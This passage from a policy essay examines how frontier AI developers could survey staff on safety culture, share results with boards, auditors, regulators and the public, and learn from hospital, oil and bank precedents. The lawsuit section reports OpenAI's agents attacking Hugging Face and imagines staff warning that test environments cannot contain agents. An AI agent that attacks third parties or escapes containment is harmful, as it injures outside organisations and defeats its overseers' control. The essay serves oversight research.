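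For example, 60% of a developer's testers might say they lacked time to test the last model. The schedule could confirm that they had four days instead of the planned ten, and interviews might reveal that the model arrived late. If the schedule showed that they had the full ten days, the interviewer would need to ask whether ten days had been a realistic plan.

### What auditors would be able to see

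An outside auditor could compare such evidence without making it public. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors get more access to staff at each higher level.

| Level | Length | Access to staff | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Usually a few weeks | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–600,000 |
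| AAL-2 | Months | Interviews across safety, security, policy and engineering | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Interviews with all relevant staff and access to internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Interviews at short notice by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It lists a company-wide assessment of safety culture among the methods for AAL-3, a level it described as very difficult to achieve at the time of publication. Auditors at AAL-2 would still ask staff how the company really makes decisions, but they could interview only some employees.

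A developer does not need to wait for AAL-3 to have its culture assessed. AAL-3 is difficult largely because it requires full access to models and constant monitoring of computing power, and a staff survey needs neither. An auditor working at AAL-2 could use a survey to decide which teams to interview. The paper suggests reviewing things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and that schedule would also suit a survey.

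Under the paper's proposal, auditors could draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. For a survey, this rule would discourage a company from using small-group suppression to hide a poor result. The auditor could ask to see the withheld figures in confidence, and would report any refusal.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors who report to a company's board need interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which staff demonstrate a process step by step. Without these, an auditor can confirm that a policy exists but not that it works. One test the paper proposes is to check the board's records for models that the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. A survey could complement this test by finding concerns that never reached the board.

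Gomez and colleagues find drawbacks in relying only on in-house auditors or only on an external firm. People outside the company may doubt that in-house auditors will judge it impartially, while an external firm may not understand its systems and safety culture. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in external specialists. For a survey under this arrangement, the external firm could keep the individual answers while the internal auditors compare the grouped results with company records. Each would have information the other lacked, making it harder for either to change the findings unnoticed.

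### Surveys without the company's consent

Outsiders can also survey staff without asking their employer for permission. The company then cannot choose the questions, pick a convenient week or withhold the answers, and staff can still give their views if their company refuses to hold a survey. Some companies might object. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over an earlier campaign, which asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

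Without a staff list, the organisers have to work out which respondents are really employees. AIWI's checks, such as questions that insiders should find trivial, reduce the number of impostors but cannot exclude them all. If 150 employees and 300 impostors tried to take part, and 90% of the employees and 10% of the impostors passed the checks, 30 of the 165 accepted respondents (18%) would be impostors. AIWI promises not to use cookies or track internet addresses, which protects respondents but makes it harder to notice one person answering several times.

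Respondents also take a greater risk. Their employer has not agreed to let them discuss their work with the organisers, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to AIWI. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could also imitate such a survey to collect secrets, so a company has a legitimate reason to warn staff about unfamiliar questionnaires.

An independent survey can still show that an official one is misleading. Suppose a developer with 2,000 employees announces that only 3%, or 60 people, have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past six months. If an outside survey found 200 employees who had done so in the same period, the true figure would be at least 10%, however the other 1,800 would have answered. To show that the official figure was wrong, the outsiders would need to be sure that most of the 200 really worked there and that none had answered twice, but they would not need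 a representative sample.

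## Who should see the results, and what should they do with them?

Everyone invited to answer a safety survey should see its main results, and the company's board should get all the grouped results directly from the firm that ran it. How much regulators, investors and the public should see is harder to decide. A company cannot easily ignore a bad public result, but staff may answer differently if they know outsiders will read the score.

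### What each recipient could do

| Recipient | What it could do | Detail it needs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Learn whether colleagues share their concerns | Company-wide results, and their own team's if it is large enough | Leaks to the press or rivals |
| Team managers | Fix local problems | Their team's results beside the company's | Hunting for the critics |
| Executives | Change budgets, staffing and deadlines | Results by division and type of work | Softening bad news before the board sees it |
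| Board | Question executives and check that they act | All grouped results, with safety teams shown separately | Pressure on executives to produce better scores |
| Auditors | Judge whether the survey was fair and decide where to look next | The board's results, the method and any withheld figures | More copies of sensitive data |
| Regulators | Decide which companies to inspect | Rates on a few fixed questions, and what the company did about them | Staff may treat the survey as an inspection |
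| Investors | Judge the risk of a costly accident and press the board | The same figures as the public | A fall in the share price that punishes candour |
| Public | Compare a company's claims with its staff's experience | A few figures with their response rates | Unfair comparisons between companies |

Seeing the results reassures respondents that someone read their answers, and it could also make it easier for those with concerns to speak up. If 40% of engineers have kept a safety concern to themselves, each of them may believe that nobody else is worried until they see the figure.

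A manager should see the team's results at the same time as the team, because a manager who gets them early can prepare an explanation or start guessing who complained. If the results are about the manager, someone else should lead the discussion.

The board should not depend on executives for its copy of the survey results. BP's executives saw figures that combined several refineries, and a board given the same summaries would have learned little about any one refinery. The simplest safeguard is for the survey firm to send executives and directors the same file on the same day.

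The board also needs time to read the results. Medicare asks hospital boards to spend at least 20% of their regular agenda and discussion time on safety, including safety culture, according to guidance from the Quality Reporting Center (2025). For a board that meets for five hours each quarter, that is at least an hour per meeting.

### How hospitals, oil companies and banks share results

Medicare asks hospitals to share their survey results with their boards and staff, but doesn't ask to see the results itself. Each hospital answers yes or no to the 25 statements in Medicare's Patient Safety Structural Measure. CDC, the federal public health agency, collects the answers for Medicare on a form called the *Patient Safety Attestation*. The form includes the statement that survey results are "shared with the governing board and hospital staff" and used to plan improvements in individual units.

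CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure Protocol* (2026) explains that a hospital earns one point for each of five groups in which it answers yes to all five statements. A hospital that answers yes to four statements in every group therefore meets 20 of the 25 requirements but scores zero. The public sees only the total out of five, so a patient cannot tell whether a hospital that scored four lost its point for failing to survey its staff or for having no patient council. Quality Reporting Center's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026) adds that a low score carries no financial penalty. Medicare planned to publish the first scores in autumn 2026, so it is too early to know whether the measure makes hospitals safer.

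Hospitals can use AHRQ's survey to meet this requirement, according to AHRQ's *Understanding the CMS Patient Safety Structural Measure Requirements for Hospitals*. AHRQ's comparison reports are private, so a hospital can take part in both schemes without the public seeing what its staff said.

England publishes much more. The National Health Service (NHS) has surveyed its staff every year since 2003, and hospital trusts must take part, according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*. The NHS Staff Survey's *National Results* includes spreadsheets with figures for each organisation. About half of the 1.5 million people invited in 2025 replied. The research charity Picker coordinates the survey for NHS England (Picker, *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*). The survey covers working life in general, and safety is only one part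 of it.

Staff can often see more of the results than the public can. Mersey Care (2025), an NHS trust in north-west England, told its employees where to find results by division, service line and team. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, uses the survey to help decide whom to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*. This gives trusts some reason to take the results seriously, but also to want flattering answers.

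Havtil, Norway's oil and gas safety regulator, runs its own survey of workers every other year, and in 2025 it surveyed offshore workers for the thirteenth time. The survey is part of a yearly risk report (RNNP), which also covers injuries, equipment that protects against blowouts and fires, and the precursors of major accidents. Havtil (2026) considers it important that unions and employers share ownership of the process and the results.

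Reporting opinions beside other evidence shows where they differ. Havtil's *Annual Report 2025* describes safety in the industry as stable and high, but Havtil also found that more than 40% of workers thought inadequate maintenance had made safety worse. According to NITO, a Norwegian engineers' union, a separate working group's report on offshore safety also described the safety level as high but recorded several concerns, particularly from employees.

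But a national average cannot identify one dangerous workplace. Norway had published these reports for several years when the well on Snorre A blew out in 2004. An average for the handful of frontier AI developers would not identify a dangerous one either.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has surveyed employees of the banks and insurers it supervises about risk culture, meaning how people there treat financial and other risks. APRA gives each company its own results alongside those of its peers, but publishes only industry-wide findings. A company therefore can't hide poor results from the regulator, but customers and investors don't learn which companies had them.

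None of this shows that one way of sharing results makes organisations safer than another. In *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas*, Jan-Erik Vinnem credits the Norwegian reports with "a very significant impact", but he helped to develop them, and we can't know how Norway would have fared without them. In England, none of the survey's 21 sub-scores improved in 2025 and two got worse, according to NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026). Patient Safety Learning, a charity, complained that national leaders too often acknowledge blame cultures without acting on them. Two decades of published results have evidently not been enough to make the health service solve the problem, although it might have been worse without them.

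### Does publication expose problems or hide them?

The best argument for publication is that executives control most of what outsiders know about a company. A developer can announce that it puts safety first even if most of its testers disagree in an internal survey, and outsiders will not know. If it must publish that figure every year, journalists can ask about it, job applicants can consider it, and directors cannot later say they did not know.

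Publication may also change the answers. Suppose 30% of a developer's staff see a serious safety problem, and all of them would report it in a private survey. If they knew the company would publish the result, a third of them might give a favourable answer to protect the company, and the reported figure would fall to 20%. The public would still learn more than it would from an unpublished survey, but the board would get a less accurate figure.

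Employees of AI developers have a particular reason to be protective. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so bad news can reduce the value of its employees' shares within minutes. Someone with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if a poor survey score lowered the price by 5%. One person's answer hardly affects the score, but colleagues may still remind each other that a poor score could cost them money.

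Publishing the results would also give managers more reason to influence them. In the NHS, the incentives go beyond reputation because several measures of success in a national equality plan are closely linked to staff survey scores, according to NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025*.

The flat English results in 2025 are some evidence against the worst version of this fear, because scores should drift upwards if publication pushes staff to give steadily more flattering answers. But answers could have become more favourable years ago and stayed that way. NHS staff also own no shares in their hospitals, so they have less to lose from a bad headline than AI developers' staff who own shares in their employer.

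A company could test for protective answers by publishing the results for only some of its questions and keeping the results for similar ones private. Staff would need to know in advance which results would be published. If 15% reported skipped checks on the public question and 28% did so on the similar private one, the public figure would be too low. The company would have to show both figures to an auditor, because otherwise it could withhold the worse one.

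Whoever turns published scores into grades may also have to defend the method in court. In November 2026, Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog, which grades American hospitals on safety. The suit alleges that Leapfrog deceived patients by presenting unvetted penalties as expert-backed grades (LaPointe, 2026, *Florida AG sues Leapfrog over ‘bogus’ hospital grades*). Whether or not the allegation is true, an AI developer that received a D for safety culture could make a similar complaint. Publishing the rates and the number of respondents would give the developer less to dispute than a letter grade would.

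### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A developer may have to disclose a survey it meant to keep private. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The orders reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, October 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A demand for documents about safeguards could easily cover a survey about whether those safeguards work.

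California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff might use survey results. The state sued in November over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If a developer had surveyed its security staff a month before a similar attack, and 45% had said that test environments could not contain its agents, a lawyer for the state would present that figure as proof that the company had been warned.

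A cautious legal department might therefore advise the company not to survey its staff. This would protect the company less than it seems to, because engineers also record their worries in emails, chat messages and bug reports, which a court can order the company to produce. A survey is most damaging to a company that reads the results and does nothing, and it could even help one that acts on them. If the developer had learned of the 45%, delayed its next test by two weeks and strengthened the environment, its lawyers would have good evidence of care.

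Lawyers could instead commission the survey, so that the company can claim it as part of confidential legal advice. A court may reject that claim if the survey's main purpose was to manage safety. The company would also have to limit who saw the results to preserve the claim, so it could not share them freely with staff.

American hospitals have a better solution. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 allows them to send safety information to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by AHRQ. Information that a hospital prepares for the organisation and reports to it is confidential and privileged, so in general nobody can subpoena it or use it in a lawsuit. Patients' medical records remain available to courts, so a hospital can't hide an injury by sending the chart there. Medicare encourages the arrangement, since a hospital must work with a listed organisation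 to earn the point for accountability and transparency.

The law protects a hospital's analysis of its mistakes, but a court can still see the facts of what happened to a patient. A similar law for AI developers could protect individual answers and written comments, but not incident logs, test results or the company's overall scores. Staff could then describe a weak safeguard without fearing that a lawyer would quote them in court.

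Critics could fairly object that companies would try to stretch the protection. A developer might label every embarrassing document part of its safety survey, and judges would have to decide which ones really were. People harmed by a model would also lose some evidence that could help them win compensation. Hospitals accepted this trade-off in an industry that already had licensing, inspections and malpractice law, whereas much of the law on frontier AI is only a year or two old.

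### What AI laws already provide

The European code gives more guidance on who should receive survey results than on what the survey should contain. Measure 8.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, divides responsibility for severe risks among four roles. The measure does not mention surveys, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Role | Who could hold it | What they could do with a survey |
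|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee | Receive all grouped results and question executives |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Fix problems in their own divisions |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | Track whether the fixes happen |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tell the board how far to trust the results |

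Separating the second and third roles matters most after a bad result. If engineers say they skip tests, the head of research has a reason to call the problem solved. The chief risk officer does not have to meet the research deadlines and can check more impartially. Because both answer to the same chief executive, the person responsible for assurance reports to the board.

Companies that sign the code must keep track of their main decisions about severe risks so that they can show the European Union's AI Office how they complied if it asks. If a board responded to a survey by hiring more testers, the AI Office could probably ask to see that decision. The companies must publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

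An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor who has to judge whether a company follows its own safety framework would benefit from knowing what the staff who apply that framework say about it. A company could share its survey results with the auditor without making them public.

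New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A survey could help the state interpret those reports. If a company reports no incidents but a third of its engineers say they would hesitate to report one, the state has reason to look more closely.

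Investors, the newest audience, might value an early warning, since a serious accident could cost them far more than a delayed launch. But a listed company is generally not allowed to give important information to some shareholders before everyone else, so investors should receive the same results as the public, at the same time. Executives and staff who see a very bad result early may have to avoid trading the company's shares until it is published.

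Listing on a stock exchange creates a further legal risk. If a company tells investors that its staff can freely raise concerns, but its own unpublished survey shows that half are afraid to, shareholders may claim after an accident that the company misled them. The company can avoid this by publishing the figure or making more modest claims.

### A tiered scheme

One compromise is to give each group only the detail it can use. The times below run from the close of the survey, and the company would set them beforehand.

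| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board, executives and auditors | All grouped results, including those for safety teams. Auditors can also inspect withheld figures. | After 2 weeks |
| All staff | Company and division results for every question, and their own team's results if it is large enough | After 4 weeks |
| Regulators, in confidence | Results for leaders, front-line staff and safety teams, with a list of planned changes | After 8 weeks |
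| Public and investors | Staff and leader rates on about ten fixed questions, response rates, and what the company has changed | After 6 months |

The two weeks before staff see the results give executives enough time to prepare a response but too little to suppress the findings. The six months before publication let the company start fixing problems and report on them. A regulator that learned of an immediate danger could act before the public release.

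The public tier would leave out small teams, even those with enough respondents to report. Suppose 20 people test models for their ability to help build weapons, and 16 of them report that they lacked time. A rival or a hostile government could use that figure to learn where the company's defences were weakest. The board and the regulator need it more than the public does.

Staff will probably leak the results if thousands of them have company-wide figures five months before publication. Some companies would respond by showing staff less of the results, which would defeat the purpose of sharing them. A better response is to accept the risk and release the public figures early if the results leak. At a listed company, lawyers may insist on giving staff and the public the results at the same time whenever they are bad enough to move the share price.

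Confidential reports to regulators also have problems. Staff may trust the survey less if they think a government will read it, particularly in a year when several governments are investigating their employers. Officials can leak the reports, and an agency may have to release them under public records laws. Sending regulators only grouped results reduces the risk to individuals but not to the company, which may then look for gentler questions.

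Critics on the other side could object that ten questions are too few and a six-month delay is too long. A frontier developer may release several models in six months, so the public would learn that staff had felt rushed only after those models were in use. A shorter delay would be better for the public if the company could still respond properly to the findings.

Companies that publish voluntarily may also look worse than those that do not. If one developer reports that 30% of its engineers fear speaking up and its competitors report nothing, customers may conclude that its engineers are the most afraid, when the company may just be more open about the problem. This would be solved if all developers published on the same terms, but that would take a law or an agreement among rivals. A single company could more realistically start by reporting to its own staff, board and auditors.

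### What happened when hospital leaders looked for problems

People who are shown a bad result expect somebody to act on it. The best evidence on what happens next comes from the same 92 American hospitals where senior managers and front-line staff differed by five points. Tucker and Singer randomly chose 24 of them for an 18-month programme starting in January 2005 and used the other 68 as controls.

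The programme sent senior managers to the same work area, such as an emergency department, where each watched a nurse, a doctor or a process for 30 minutes to two hours. The managers also held an open meeting there, called a safety forum, where staff could describe their concerns. They then met to decide which problems to tackle and who would be responsible, and the researchers encouraged them to tell staff what they had done. After about three months, they moved on to another area.

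Before and after the programme, nurses rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that quality and safety were improving. Tucker and Singer (2013) report in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* that ratings in the programme's 56 work areas worsened by 0.17 points relative to 138 similar areas in control hospitals. That is about four points on a scale from 0 to 100. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to a fall of about a third of a point, so the programme probably lowered nurses' ratings, though by how much is uncertain.

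Random selection makes this stronger evidence than most studies of safety climate offer. It is weaker than it could have been because four of the 24 hospitals did not complete the programme and 20 of the 68 control hospitals did not complete the second survey. The study also relied on nurses' opinions because hospitals would not share data on safety incidents. The programme could have prevented injuries without nurses noticing, or it could have prevented none.

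Managers visited 91% of the work areas, and each area had an average of 3.4 visits. Managers and staff found about 19 problems per area and acted on 11, so lack of effort by managers does not explain the result. Improvement in nurses' ratings was barely correlated with the number of visits (−0.10) or the presence of a safety forum (0.03).

The programme went better where more of the solved problems were easy ones that a hospital could fix within 30 days. In the study's regression, which covered the 24 areas that had rated their problems, an increase of 27 percentage points in the share of easy fixes was associated with a rating about 0.27 points higher. (The study's text gives 1.0 point, which seems to misread the coefficient.) Solving the problems with the greatest potential for harm made no detectable difference. Ratings also improved more where a senior manager was responsible for getting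 the problem solved.

Hospitals chose which problems to solve and who would be responsible, so these last findings are weaker than the main one. A well-run unit might solve more easy problems and also improve for other reasons.

*Going Through the Motions* (Tucker and Singer, 2010), an earlier paper on the programme, looked instead at whether staff at every level thought senior managers understood the hospital's risks. Identifying about 64 more problems was associated with a slight fall in ratings, from 3.80 to 3.72, and acting on an extra 36% of the problems identified was associated with a slight rise, from 3.80 to 3.83. The researchers did not assign hospitals to find many or few problems, so those that found the most may simply have had more to find.

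Telling staff about the action did not reliably help either. Front-line ratings were lower in hospitals that reported back on more problems. Two hospitals, which the paper calls Pondview and Randolph Regional, suggest why. Managers at Pondview said they had investigated or acted on 91% of the problems and told staff about 83% of them, but front-line ratings fell sharply. When patients' relatives blocked an emergency exit because intensive care had no waiting room, the chief nurse sent them to one at the far end of the building. The chief nurse also lectured a nurse on privacy law for leaving a medication record open.

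Randolph Regional was among the hospitals that improved the most, although it acted on only 31% of its problems and reported giving staff no feedback. When operating theatre staff complained about old and faulty anaesthesia monitors, it bought six new ones, which everyone who worked there would have noticed.

Other studies of leadership visits, summarised by Tucker and Singer, had mixed results too. In one study, only two of seven hospitals kept their visits going for three years. Those two reported a better safety climate, but the study did not report what happened at the five that stopped. At a Veterans Affairs hospital, the climate worsened in two units that held visits and stayed the same or improved in two that did not. Another study found that visits improved the views only of staff who took part.

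Open discussion has a little more support. A children's hospital in San Diego improved its climate after staff began meeting the chief executive to discuss their concerns, but the forums in the randomised study made no visible difference. None of these meetings was specifically about survey results, so they are only indirect evidence that an AI developer should discuss its scores with staff. Discussion is still a sensible way to find out what a score means before trying to change it.

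Singer warned in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that hospitals that ask about problems and then do nothing create "a negative spiral around safety culture". Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* similarly suggests that policymakers might achieve more by helping hospitals learn to solve problems than by requiring a particular programme. A law that required AI developers to run surveys, but not to report what they had done about the results, could have the same weakness as a hospital visit that changed nothing.

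An AI developer could begin with one or two problems that it can fix within a month. If testers say they cannot get access to the final version of a model, an executive could take responsibility for giving it to them before the next launch. Staff would see the change and might then believe that harder changes were possible. But the company would be foolish to fix only easy problems because they improve its score. A weak system for containing AI agents might take a year to replace, with little visible progress in the meantime, and could still be the problem most likely to cause a disaster.

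### Why the gap may close

A smaller gap in the next survey would not by itself show that the company had solved anything. Suppose 10% of leaders and 30 of 100 front-line staff report a serious problem in the first year. The table shows three ways the gap could shrink from 20 points to 5.

| What happened | Leaders | Staff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Leaders learned about the problem, but nobody has fixed it yet | 25% | 30% | 5 |
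| The company fixed the problem for half of the staff affected | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 18 of the 30 critics resigned | 10% | 15% | 5 |

The hospital study gives some reason to expect leaders' answers to change first. Where hospitals identified more problems, senior managers' ratings fell further than front-line workers', presumably because the workers already knew about the problems. An AI developer's overall score could therefore get worse in the first year of a successful effort, as executives learn about problems their engineers already face. If the board criticised executives for the lower score, they would learn to give more favourable answers next time.

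Greater realism among leaders is worth having only if it leads to action. If leaders' rate rises to 25% and staff's rate is still 30% two years later, both groups know about the problem but it remains unsolved. Staff may then be more discouraged than when they could believe that executives didn't know.

The last two rows of the table are identical, so the company can't tell them apart from the scores. It would have to look at who left and what they said in their exit questionnaires, then check whether the problem was still there. If testers had complained of too little time, the schedule for the latest launch would show whether they now got more. The company could also use the schedule to detect cases where staff had become more hopeful because of an executive's good speech, but testers had no more time than before.
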